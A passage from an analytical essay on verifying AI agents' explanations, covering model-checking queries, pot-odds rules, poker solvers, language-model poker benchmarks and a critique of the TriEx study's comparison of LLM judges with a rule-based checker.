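For a goal such as reaching the exit of a grid, the program computes two quantities. *V*(*s*) is the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the goal from state *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is that probability if the agent takes action *a* now and plays perfectly afterwards. The two are related by

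*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *V*(*s*′), summed over all next states *s*′,

*V*(*s*) = the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) among the available actions.

At the goal, *V* is 1. In a *dead end*, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, *V* is 0.

Suppose an agent stands on a slippery grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The tile to the right has value 0.9, the tiles above and to the left have value 0.7, and the tile below is a hole with value 0.

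| Move | Calculation | *Q*(*s*, *a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.79 |
| Up | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.63 |
| Down | 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.16 |

So *V*(*s*) is 0.79, and the *set of optimal actions* contains only "right". If two moves tied for the highest value, the set would contain both, and a checker would accept either. This matters for explanations because "right was the only good move" and "right was one of the best moves" are different claims.

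Gross and Spieker turn these values into ten types of query. Some are about a single state's chance of success, its best or worst action, the ranking of all its actions, or whether it is a *bottleneck* that every successful route must pass through. The program tests for a bottleneck by making the state impossible to leave and checking whether the goal becomes unreachable. Other queries require the model to determine whether a group of states contains a bottleneck or a dead end, or which of two states is more promising, which is safer or which is the bottleneck. To assess safety, the program computes the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state.

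The answers are exact for the formal model, but the language model is given a description in words. If the description leaves out a rule or states it ambiguously, the program and the language model are solving different problems. Gross and Spieker wrote the descriptions by hand and note that rewording an environment can change the scores.

### What the model-checking tests found

The tests used seven environments: a slippery grid, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a water-measuring puzzle, and tasks involving deliveries, stock trading, job scheduling and a dam. For each query type, the program selected up to 20 cases likely to be difficult, such as states where few actions were optimal. Three open-weight models answered the queries, and random answers served as a baseline.

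| Respondent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a reasoning model | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B, a very small model | 0.43 |

Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing but 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. Gemma 3 1B did worse than chance only on the cases selected for difficulty. When Gross and Spieker picked states at random, it scored 0.55, against 0.54 for random answers. Selecting for difficulty had a modest effect overall. Scores were lower than with random picking in 75 of 220 comparisons, higher in 61 and the same in 84.

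Some results also rest on fewer than 20 cases. On the slippery grid, the scores for naming the best action, such as 0.27 and 0.55, are consistent with 11 cases. In several safety comparisons, every respondent scored either 0 or 1, which suggests very few cases.

The grading method is less clear than the exact values it relies on. According to Gross and Spieker, a stated probability counts as correct only if it equals *V*(*s*). Random guesses would almost never match an exact probability, yet random answers scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on this query. The scores look more like partial credit for close answers. For example, if the score were 1 minus the size of the error, uniformly random guesses would average 0.5 when the true value was 0 or 1, and 0.75 when it was 0.5. So the 0.85 for Qwen3.5 is better read as an average score than as the share of its answers that were right.

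### Whether a faithful explainer must pass

Gross and Spieker argue that a model must pass such queries to explain a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) faithfully. They hold that any explanation of a policy breaks down into claims about the environment, such as that one action is worse than another or that a state is unsafe, so a model that gets these claims wrong cannot faithfully explain any policy in that environment.

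This works when the policy depends on the values. Suppose an agent computes *Q* for every move and picks the highest. An explainer that rates "up" as the best move on the slippery grid will either fail to explain why the agent went right or invent a reason.

But many policies do not depend on the values. A script might move right whenever no wall blocks its way. "It moves right whenever it can" faithfully explains every step to the right, and a model can give that explanation without knowing any probabilities. The agent that misread a club as a heart and faithfully explained its own call is another counterexample.

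Gross and Spieker partly address this by noting that the same method can analyze a fixed policy. The program would then compute the chance of success if the agent kept following that policy, rather than if it played perfectly. For the script that moves right, this would correctly predict how often it falls into a hole, but it would not identify the script's rule as the reason for its moves.

The experiment did not test explanations either, because the models gave short structured answers about optimal play and had no agent's move to explain. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that a pass does not show that a model's wording is causally faithful to its own computation. Naming the best action in selected states also does not show that the model could reach the goal by playing.

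A model that often fails these queries will probably make false statements when it explains moves in the same environment. A judge that cannot rank the moves itself also cannot reliably spot a false claim that "up" was the best move. Researchers could therefore use these queries to screen judges before asking them to score explanations.

### Chess endgames and the limits of exact values

*Endgame tablebases* are another source of exact answers in chess. These databases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except those in which castling is still possible. Programs build them by working backwards from every checkmate, marking the positions from which a player can force one until they find no more. The remaining positions are draws. Because chess involves no chance, the values are wins, draws and losses rather than probabilities.

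A tablebase can show whether a move kept a win and whether it was the only winning move. The answer depends on which rules the tablebase includes, such as the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The widely used Syzygy tablebases mark wins that this rule would turn into draws. If an agent writes that it gave up a pawn because the ending was drawn anyway, a tablebase can confirm that the ending was drawn, but not that this was why the agent gave up the pawn.

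Hold'em has no comparable database. Counting gives the exact chance of a heart on the last card, but the value of a call also depends on the opponent's hidden cards and later bets. The rules do not determine how the opponent will bet. The game tree is also far too large for a program to examine node by node. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 10<sup>164</sup> nodes for two-player no-limit hold'em. Poker checkers that grade decisions therefore rely on estimated equity and rules of thumb.

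## Pot odds as a standard for good play

The published poker checkers use a rule of thumb that compares a hand's equity with the pot odds. The calculation behind it assumes that the player is choosing between calling and folding, that nobody bets again, and that the equity figure is right. Each assumption often fails in real hands.

### Where the rule comes from

Let *P* be the pot, including the bet the player faces, *c* the price of a call and *e* the player's equity. A player who calls wins *P* with probability *e* and loses *c* otherwise, so the average gain is

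*eP* − (1 − *e*)*c*.

Folding gains nothing. The two choices are therefore equal when

*e* = *c* / (*P* + *c*),

which is the formula for pot odds. With *P* at 120 and *c* at 40, the flush draw's 19.6% falls short of the required 25%, so the player should fold.

Yufeng Wang extends this into a rule for three actions: fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it exceeds them by less than 0.05, and raise otherwise. The derivation supports only the boundary between folding and calling, so the 0.05 margin for raising is a convention. Wang presents the rule as a simple, reproducible reference, not as optimal play.

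### Bets still to come

Suppose the flush arrives and the opponent pays off another bet. If the player wins an average of *X* extra chips in those cases, the call breaks even when

*e*(*P* + *X*) = (1 − *e*)*c*.

For the flush draw, *X* is (37/9) × 40 − 120, or about 44 chips. If the player wins an average of 45 more chips each time the flush completes, calling is correct and the rule gives the wrong answer. The player could reach that average by betting 80 into the river pot of 160, if the opponent calls 56% of the time. Poker players call this expected extra money *implied odds*.

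Later bets can also make a call worse. An eight-high flush loses to a higher one, and a player who bets it confidently may lose far more than the original 40. The possible loss grows with the number of chips remaining, so a rule that ignores later betting is a less reliable test of a call when stacks are deep. In Wang's simulator, every player starts each hand with 1,000 big blinds, five times as many as in the main benchmark against a solver.

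### Bluffs, raises and free cards

A player can also win by making everyone else fold, and equity does not measure that chance. If a player with no hope of winning a showdown bets *b* into a pot of *P*, the bluff breaks even when the opponent folds with probability

*b* / (*P* + *b*).

Robinson (2026), in *Was This Huge River Bluff with 9-High Actually GTO Approved?*, describes a tournament hand in which Y Schneider held a nine and a seven, neither of which had made a pair. On the river, Schneider bet 3,875,000 into a pot of 3,565,000. For the bluff to break even, the opponent, Pedro Neves, had to fold about 52% of the time. Neves had a flush and called, but one call doesn't show that the bluff was a mistake. Wang's rule would count the bluff as a mistake however often Neves folded, because it allows a bet only when equity is above 0.05, and Schneider's was close to zero.

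The opposite error occurs when the player can stay in for free. The pot odds are then zero, so the rule prescribes a bet with any equity above 0.05. The player in the big blind often has this option before the flop. Even the weakest starting hand, a three and a two of different suits, has an equity of about 0.32 against one random hand, so the rule prescribes a raise with every hand.

Suppose the opponent in the flush-draw hand had checked instead of betting 40. The pot is 80, and the player can check to see the last card for free. If nobody bets afterwards, checking is worth 0.196 × 80, or about 15.7 chips. Betting 40 loses about 8.7 chips on average if the opponent always calls. Betting is better than checking only if the opponent folds more than about 27% of the time, and the pot-odds rule does not account for how often the opponent folds.

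The threshold is also different for a bet that nobody will fold to. With *k* opponents calling, each extra chip the player bets adds *k* + 1 chips to the pot, so the player profits when equity exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). This is 1/2 against one caller and 1/3 against two. A threshold set 0.05 above the pot odds would match these values only by coincidence.

### Hands with no single correct action

The rule's answer is sometimes no better than the alternative. Suppose an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 100, and the player's hand beats every bluff but loses to everything else. The player pays 100 for a chance to win 200, and so needs one-third equity to break even. If exactly one in three of the opponent's bets is a bluff, calling and folding both average zero. In a simple model of the river, this is the equilibrium proportion of bluffs. An opponent who bluffed more often would lose to a player who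 always called. Bluffing less often would win the opponent nothing extra from a player who always folded.

Kuhn poker, a miniature game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn analyzed in 1950, can illustrate the whole argument. The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. The only bet allowed is one chip, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. Researchers still use the game to test poker algorithms, as in *BluffJAX* (2026).

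In one equilibrium, the first player always checks. The second player then bets with every king and with one jack in three. A first player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the opponent started with a jack or a king with equal probability. For every three kings that bet, one jack does, so the queen wins a quarter of the time. The pot is three chips and the price is one, which makes the pot odds a quarter as well. The average gain from a call is

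(1/4) × 3 − (3/4) × 1 = 0.

The first player must still call with a queen one time in three. When the second player holds the jack, the first player is equally likely to hold a queen or a king. The first player always calls with a king and folds a queen two times in three, so a bluff with the jack succeeds a third of the time. The bluff wins two chips when it succeeds and loses one when it fails, which again averages zero. If the first player called less often with a queen, the second player could profit by bluffing with every jack.

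Because the queen's equity equals the pot odds, Wang's rule would require a call every time. A checker using this rule would mark as errors two thirds of the decisions an equilibrium player makes with the queen.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that this example illustrates. An *expected-value mistake* is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is an action that belongs in the equilibrium mix but that the player takes too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, no single throw loses value against an opponent who throws at random, yet a player who always throws rock is easy to beat. One logged decision can reveal an expected-value mistake, but detecting a frequency mistake requires many similar decisions.

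### How programs estimate equity

The Kuhn example also shows that equity depends on how the opponent plays. Against a bet, the queen would win half the time if the second player bluffed with every jack, but would always lose if the second player never bluffed. A program that computes equity for a checker therefore has to make an assumption about the opponent's cards, which can matter more than the arithmetic.

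The simulated deals that programs use to estimate equity, a method known as *Monte Carlo* sampling, give slightly different results from run to run. For a true equity *e* and *n* deals, its standard error is about

√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

At an equity near 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.022 for the 500 deals Wang used and 0.016 for 1,000. About 95% of estimates from 500 deals fall within 0.045 of the true value, which is nearly as large as the 0.05 margin between a call and a raise. If the true equity is 0.02 above a threshold, the estimate falls on the wrong side of it about 19% of the time. Fixing the random seed makes the verdict repeatable but no more accurate. Using 10,000 deals reduces the standard error to 0.005.

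Simulating more deals does not correct a wrong assumption about the opponent. The simplest programs assume the opponent is equally likely to hold any two unseen cards, but players who bet tend to hold better cards than a random hand. The table shows how the flush draw's equity changes with the opponent's hand. The figures come from counting every possible last card and, in the first row, every possible opponent hand.

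| Opponent's cards | Equity of the flush draw |
|---|---|
| Any two unseen cards, all equally likely | 34.3% |
| King of spades, jack of diamonds (a pair of kings) | 20.5% |
| King of spades, king of diamonds (three kings) | 15.9% |
| Ace and jack of hearts (a higher flush draw) | 13.6% |
| Six and five of spades (a weaker draw) | 84.1% |

Against random cards, the hand can win without a heart, for instance by pairing the eight. Its equity of 34.3% exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05, so Wang's rule requires a raise. Against a pair of kings, the same rule requires a fold, even though the agent, its explanation and the visible cards are the same.

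Wang doesn't specify how the simulation chooses opponents' cards. Dai and colleagues don't specify this either for the calculator that gave GPT-4o's king and ten about 60%, but that is roughly the hand's equity against one random hand. Against ace-king, its equity would be about 25%. So whether GPT-4o was wrong to call the hand weak depends partly on what the opponent's actions suggested about their cards.

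A better program assigns the opponent a *range*, a set of possible hands with a probability for each, and updates it after every action. The update requires a theory of how the opponent plays, which a *solver* provides by computing strategies for both players together.

### Solvers as a reference

Most poker solvers build on *counterfactual regret minimization*. The program starts with arbitrary strategies and plays them against each other. At each decision, it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its *regret*. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. With totals of 2 for calling, 4 for folding and −3 for raising, it would call a third of the time, fold two thirds of the time and never raise. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's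 loss, the average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

Researchers measure how close a strategy is to equilibrium by its *exploitability*, which is how much a perfectly adapted opponent could win against it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Programs can calculate exploitability in Kuhn poker, but full hold'em requires approximations and a lot of computation. Li and colleagues cite more than 15 million core-hours for Libratus, a program that reached superhuman strength in the two-player game.

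A solver corrects several faults of the pot-odds rule by accounting for later bets, bluffs and the opponent's range, and by giving a value for every action. A checker can then score a move by how much less it is worth than the best one. With the queen in Kuhn poker, calling and folding have the same value, so both pass.

These values still assume that the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy. If the second player in Kuhn poker never bluffs, calling with the queen always loses one more chip than folding, yet a solver would rate the two actions as equal. Equilibrium play protects against the worst case in a two-player game but may not win the most from a weak opponent. For an honors thesis, Yuanheng Li (2026) built a poker system that adapts to its opponents. It lost to Slumbot, a strong program that plays close to equilibrium, but won considerably more than Slumbot did from opponents who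 played far from equilibrium.

Researchers often encourage language-model agents to adapt to their opponents. Suppose an agent in *TriEx* calls because it has noted that an opponent bluffs often. A solver that ignores these notes may count the call as a mistake, even though the call is profitable and the agent explained it honestly.

Users also have to give a solver the right stack sizes, bet sizes and objective. In tournaments, prize money does not rise in proportion to chips, so a call that gains chips on average can lose money. A checker that uses the wrong objective will therefore mark good decisions as errors. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) reports that GTO Wizard, a commercial solver, can now work out decisions before the flop for up to nine players, with either chips or prize money as the objective.

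### More than two players

With three or more players, equilibrium loses its main guarantee. In a two-player game, a player who follows an equilibrium will average at least the equilibrium value, whatever the opponent does, because one side's loss is the other's gain. With three players, one player's mistake can lower the second player's average and raise the third's. There may also be several equilibria, and if each player follows a different one, the group is not playing any of them.

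Programs can still play these games very well. Pluribus reached superhuman strength at multiplayer hold'em in 2019. Commercial tools are improving too, and *GTO Wizard Review 2026* (Pitt and Robinson, 2026) lists custom solving for several players both before and after the flop. But a checker built on such a tool compares the agent with a strong player whose choices have no worst-case guarantee. Wang's tables seated four language models, and Wang's stated reason for using the simpler rule is that an exact equilibrium is hard to compute for that many players.

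### A claim about odds that a program can refute

The faults of pot odds as a standard for play matter less when an explanation makes a claim about the odds themselves. In 2025 the statistician and poker player Nate Silver asked OpenAI's o3 to invent and narrate an eight-player hand, then analyzed the result in Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*. One character, a mathematics professor called Grace, held the ace of diamonds and the two of clubs. After three opponents had raised, Grace, who had $25 in the pot, called $625 more, "liking the direct odds".

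A program can test that phrase. By o3's count, the pot was $2,070 after the betting before the flop. Even counting all of that money, Grace needed about 30% equity to justify her $625 call, and she actually needed more because some of the chips went in later. Her opponents held ace-king, ace-six and a pair of nines. The only ace left in the deck would have given ace-king a better hand than hers, so her equity was far below 30%.

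"Direct odds" compares the current pot with the amount needed to call, so possible winnings from later bets, the usual defense of a losing call, cannot make the statement true. The program checks what the explanation asserts, which is easier than deciding how Grace should have played. In this hand the two judgments happen to agree, since Silver reports that a solver would fold almost everything except a pair of aces and a few bluffs, and would raise with those instead of calling.

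Another decision in the same hand would be harder for a program to settle. The player with the nines faced a large raise, and Silver writes that if everyone else had folded, a player with nines would be "basically indifferent" between calling and folding. In that case, an explanation favoring either action could be reasonable, and a checker that accepted only one action would wrongly reject reasonable explanations for the other.

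### How well language models play now

The clearest measurements come from matches against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. In early 2026, Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 two-player hands against it without a calculator or other tools. Their statistical correction for luck cuts the number of hands needed to about a tenth. Li and colleagues ran matches against the same program in May, with and without *PokerSkill*, their system of expert advice. Results are in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands.

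| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| A player who always folds when facing a bet | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |

For comparison, a strong professional usually wins around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Provost and colleagues. GPT-4 would have lost less by folding. The best models of spring 2026 were still clearly behind the solver, but GPT-5.5 lost less than Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition, in 2018.

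Some of the remaining losses came from misreading cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as suited or the reverse. The models also varied their actions too little. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know what it held. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so it never exploited this. The results may therefore understate how much the models would lose to a player who adapts.

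Other tests rank the models by playing them against one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 two-player hands among ten models available in February 2026. It dealt each sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. These margins are much larger than a professional's because the weaker models gave away so many chips. The models had to explain their decisions using concepts such as pot odds, so their mentions of pot odds may reflect the instructions as much as the decisions.

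Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 finished first here too, but only slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost much less to run.

The newest ranking comes from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which compared 39 models across ten games. Its poker results run to October 8, 2026, and cover 28 of the models in nearly 30,000 matches of 100 hands each. Overall strength across the games did not fully predict strength at poker. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first release, but GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches, while Claude Opus 5 did better at most of the board games. No solver took part, so the ranking does not show how much closer the models released since May have come to equilibrium play.

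A low score from a pot-odds checker may partly reflect flaws in the rule rather than in the play. Li and colleagues note that hand-written rule-based players have historically trailed solvers by tens of big blinds per 100 hands, even though their rules were far more elaborate than a comparison of equity with pot odds. GPT-5.5 trailed by about 13 without help, so it probably plays better than the rule that would be used to grade it, and some of the moves marked as errors will be better than the ones the rule recommends.

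## A poker study comparing language-model judges with a rule-based checker

The fullest comparison of judges with a rule-based checker is *TriEx*, which Wang and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Six language models scored poker explanations for faithfulness, and a program scored the same decisions. The rank correlation between each judge's scores and the program's was between 0.29 and 0.39, but another table in the paper gives a correlation of 0.78 between judge and program. The two results would support very different conclusions about how well a judge can replace a program, and the paper's explanation for the gap does not fit its own data.

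### The games

The agents were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. All six date from 2025, and several were among their makers' cheaper models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use.

The agents shared tables with five scripted players. One called often and rarely raised, one played many hands and raised often, and a "maniac" raised with almost anything. The other two played few hands, one timidly and the other forcefully. The agents did not know who their opponents were. Because the scripts never change, the researchers can use them to check what the agents come to believe about other players.

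The games consisted of 50 "battles" of 30 hands each. Every player began a battle with 3,000 chips, and the forced bets (blinds) were 5 and 10, so each stack was worth 300 big blinds. Stacks of 100 big blinds are common in ordinary cash games, and deeper stacks make a pot-odds rule less reliable.

The researchers audited 2,427 of the agents' decisions: 1,533 before the flop, 411 on the flop, 291 on the turn and 192 on the river. These are apparently a sample, since 1,500 hands would produce roughly 3,000 decisions before the flop even with only two agents at each table. The researchers do not explain how they chose these decisions, so the rates below may not hold for all the agents' play.

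### What the judges had to score

The same six models then judged the recorded decisions one at a time. The prompt set firm limits for some of the five scores.

| Score | What the judge compares | Limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hand strength | The stated strength with the program's rating of weak, medium or strong | At most 2 if the explanation gives no strength or the wrong one; 4 or 5 if it matches |
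| Attitude to risk | The stated attitude with the size of the bet | At most 3 if the explanation gives no attitude; at most 2 if it contradicts the size of the bet |
| Goal | The stated goal with what the action does | None |
| Use of opponent profiles | The agent's notes on its opponents with its explanation and action | None |
| Overall faithfulness | The explanation with the "real decision process" | A hint to give at most 2 after any major contradiction |

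The last score measures something the judge cannot see, so in practice the judge has to infer it from the other four comparisons. The hint encourages this.

The limits can penalize an honest explanation. An agent that calls itself conservative can score no higher than 2 for its attitude to risk if it raises by 75% of the pot or more. Before the flop, the forced bets put 15 chips in the pot, and the smallest legal opening raise is to 20. If the prompt's ratio divides the raise by the pot, as its name suggests, that raise is 133% of the pot. An agent that makes it with a good hand and calls it conservative would break the rule, although most players would consider the description fair. If the judge treats this as a major contradiction, the overall score falls to 2 as well.

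Each model could also be asked to judge its own explanations. Wang and colleagues do not report the results without those cases, so a tendency to favor familiar reasoning could have affected the scores. The judge's prompt includes a field for the player's name, but they do not say whether that name identified the model.

### What the checker computes

The checker also gives a score from 1 to 5 and decides whether to flag a decision as a rationalization. Wang and colleagues list its criteria as pot odds, legality and the stack-to-pot ratio, and mention a stricter version that also limits raise sizes. They do not give the scoring formula, the weights or the threshold for a flag. Legality may have no effect, because the game engine corrected illegal moves before executing them.

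The program estimates equity by simulation, drawing the opponents' cards at random from the rest of the deck. It therefore ignores what the opponents' bets reveal about their hands. This can make a losing call look profitable, as in the flush draw example.

The judge's prompt lists a hand-strength figure from the same environment, next to the pot odds, under the heading "Objective stats". A judge can therefore repeat the checker's main comparison, along with any error in the equity estimate. Wang and colleagues describe the checker as an independent reference that reduces shared bias. The checker does not read text the way a language model does, but it uses much of the same numerical evidence as the judge, so some of their agreement results from the study's design.

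### How closely each judge matched the checker

The table gives the rank correlation between each judge's overall faithfulness score and the checker's score.

| Judge | All decisions | Before the flop | Flop | Turn | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
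| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The six judges' average correlation with the checker is 0.35. If scores were bell-shaped with no ties, a judge and the checker would put two randomly chosen decisions in the same order about 62% of the time at that correlation, compared with 50% by chance and 79% at a correlation of 0.78. After the flop, the average correlation is only a little above 0.2, which corresponds to about 57%.

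Wang and colleagues conclude that judges become less reliable as decisions become more complex, but the checker may also become less reliable. An opponent who has bet on the flop, turn and river rarely holds two random cards, so an equity estimate that assumes random cards is probably least trustworthy at the end of a hand. A judge that took the betting into account would then be right to disagree with the checker. The correlations alone cannot show whether the errors come from the judges or the checker.

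The strength of the hand made an even larger difference. The judges' correlations with the checker averaged 0.44 for weak hands, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.13 for strong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that strong hands require more precise numerical reasoning. Another possible explanation is that strong hands nearly always have enough equity to justify staying in, so the checker may give most of them similar scores. That would leave little variation for the judges' scores to match. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread of scores within each group, which would help to decide between these explanations.

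Agreement was closer on raises, averaging 0.49, than on folds (0.27) or calls (0.23). Wang and colleagues think a raise is easier to audit because it is a clear commitment. The judge's prompt also matters, because it lists the stack-to-pot ratio and the size of a raise relative to the pot and the stack, and gives rules for using them. The stricter checker also uses the stack-to-pot ratio and limits on raise sizes, so the judge and the checker may be applying similar rules to similar numbers when they assess raises.

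### Average scores and rationalization flags

A second set of results, not broken down by judge, compares the checker with what the paper calls the oracle. The correlation is much higher in this set.

| Decisions | Number | Checker's mean score | Judge's mean score | Flagged by checker | Flagged by judge | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,427 | 4.37 | 3.56 | 21% | 43% | 0.78 |
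| Before the flop | 1,533 | 4.49 | 3.92 | 15% | 31% | 0.78 |
| Flop | 411 | 4.13 | 3.03 | 27% | 61% | 0.67 |
| Turn | 291 | 4.14 | 2.88 | 33% | 64% | 0.69 |
| River | 192 | 4.23 | 2.86 | 39% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Low-risk actions | 2,149 | 4.49 | 3.71 | 11% | 38% | 0.77 |
| High-risk actions | 278 | 3.44 | 2.41 | 100% | 77% | 0.61 |

The checker flagged all 278 high-risk actions as rationalizations, and these make up over half of its roughly 510 flags. It is hard to believe that all 278 explanations were faulty, and the judge did not flag about 64 of them. More likely, the checker flags any high-risk action, whatever the agent wrote. If so, an agent that makes a large bluff and openly explains it as a bluff would count as rationalizing. The paper does not define "high-risk", so readers cannot tell which bluffs this would affect.

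The checker's flags and scores also conflict. It flagged every high-risk action, yet those actions averaged 3.44 out of 5. Between the flop and the river, its average score rose slightly, from 4.13 to 4.23, while its flags became more common. Anyone using the checker as a reference would reach opposite conclusions about those rounds depending on whether they used its flags or its scores.

The judge flagged about twice as many decisions as the checker. Wang and colleagues interpret the extra flags as softer failures, such as vague or weakly supported explanations, that fixed rules can miss. That may be true of some, but the paper offers no separate evidence that the extra flags are correct. The judge flagged about 580 more low-risk actions than the checker, while the checker flagged about 64 more high-risk actions than the judge, which implies that they disagreed on at least a quarter of all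 decisions.

The results for individual agents show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Agent | Checker's mean score | Judge's mean score | Flagged by checker | Flagged by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.59 | 3.92 | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.57 | 4.06 | 16% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.43 | 3.74 | 25% | 33% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 4.42 | 3.46 | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.25 | 3.25 | 20% | 55% |
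| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.07 | 3.19 | 32% | 52% |

The judge and the checker rank the six agents almost identically by average score, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They differ only in the order of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their rankings by flag rate agree much less, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The checker flagged Grok 3 Mini least often for rationalizing, whereas the judge flagged three other agents less often than it. Neither correlation is precise, because both are based on only six agents.

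### How the researchers interpret the results

Wang and colleagues conclude from these scores that agents' explanations become less faithful as the game becomes more complex, with a sharp change at the flop. They also conclude that judges detect "substantive decision structure" and do not merely reward a plausible story.

The first conclusion depends on low scores indicating unfaithfulness. But mistakes also lower the scores of honest explanations, and an agent is more likely to make them after the flop, when it has more cards to misread, more bets to interpret and harder choices to make. The tables show only that explanations after the flop fit the program's numbers, or the judge's expectations, less well.

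A positive correlation with the checker is relevant but weak evidence for the second conclusion. The judge is given the pot odds and the hand strength, so it could match the checker to some extent without using the explanation. The researchers could have tested this by having the judges score the same decisions with the explanations removed or swapped between hands. If the correlation had stayed the same, the explanations would have contributed nothing to it.

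Wang and colleagues describe the checker as a deterministic reference "rather than a ground-truth measure of explanation correctness", and they expect only moderate agreement between it and the judge because the two measure different things. They recommend using judges for diagnosis and relying more on categories and rankings than on absolute scores. This caution is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper, where they take weaker agreement with the checker to mean that the judge is less reliable and offer judge-assessed faithfulness as one dimension of a benchmark for comparing models.

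### How far the judges agreed with one another

Wang and colleagues say averaging explains how the correlation could rise from around 0.35 to 0.78. They write that the individual judges vary, but that their combined judgments agree more strongly with the checker. Whether averaging can raise the correlation this much depends on how similar the judges' scores are.

The paper measures that similarity using the rank correlation between each pair of judges and *Cohen's κ*, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, given how often each judge uses each score. The quadratic version used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

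Both measures appear only as colored grids without numbers. According to the text, most pairs of judges have a "moderate to high" κ for overall faithfulness, and their rank correlations are uniformly high. The rank-correlation grids also include a seventh judge, GPT-5 mini, which is not in the comparison with the checker.

Agreement was weaker on the more specific scores. It was lowest for the use of opponent profiles and for whether the action fitted the stated goal, where the prompt leaves much to the judge. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real room for interpretation. That explanation fits those two scores but not the hand-strength score, on which the judges agreed only moderately. For hand strength, the judge only has to compare the agent's label with the label in the prompt, which a short program could do without error, and give a low score if they differ. The judges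 could reasonably differ over whether a match deserves a 4 or a 5, but larger differences suggest that some of them were not following the rule.

### Why averaging does not explain the higher figure

Averaging several judges helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990), an article about ratings in clinical research, reported that a simple equation predicts the validity of an averaged rating very accurately. The calculation for *TriEx* needs only three quantities. Let *k* be the number of judges, *m* their average correlation with the checker and *r* the average correlation between two judges. If each judge's scores have a variance of 1, the variance of their average is

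(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*,

and its covariance with the checker's scores, also scaled to a variance of 1, is *m*. The correlation between the averaged judge and the checker is therefore

*R* = *m* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

With six judges and an average correlation of 0.353, the result depends on *r* as follows:

| Average correlation between two judges (*r*) | Correlation of the averaged judge with the checker (*R*) |
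|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 |

Reaching 0.78 would require an average correlation between judges of about 0.05, so one judge's ranking of the explanations would be almost no help in predicting another's. With a seventh judge of similar quality, the required correlation would rise only to 0.07.

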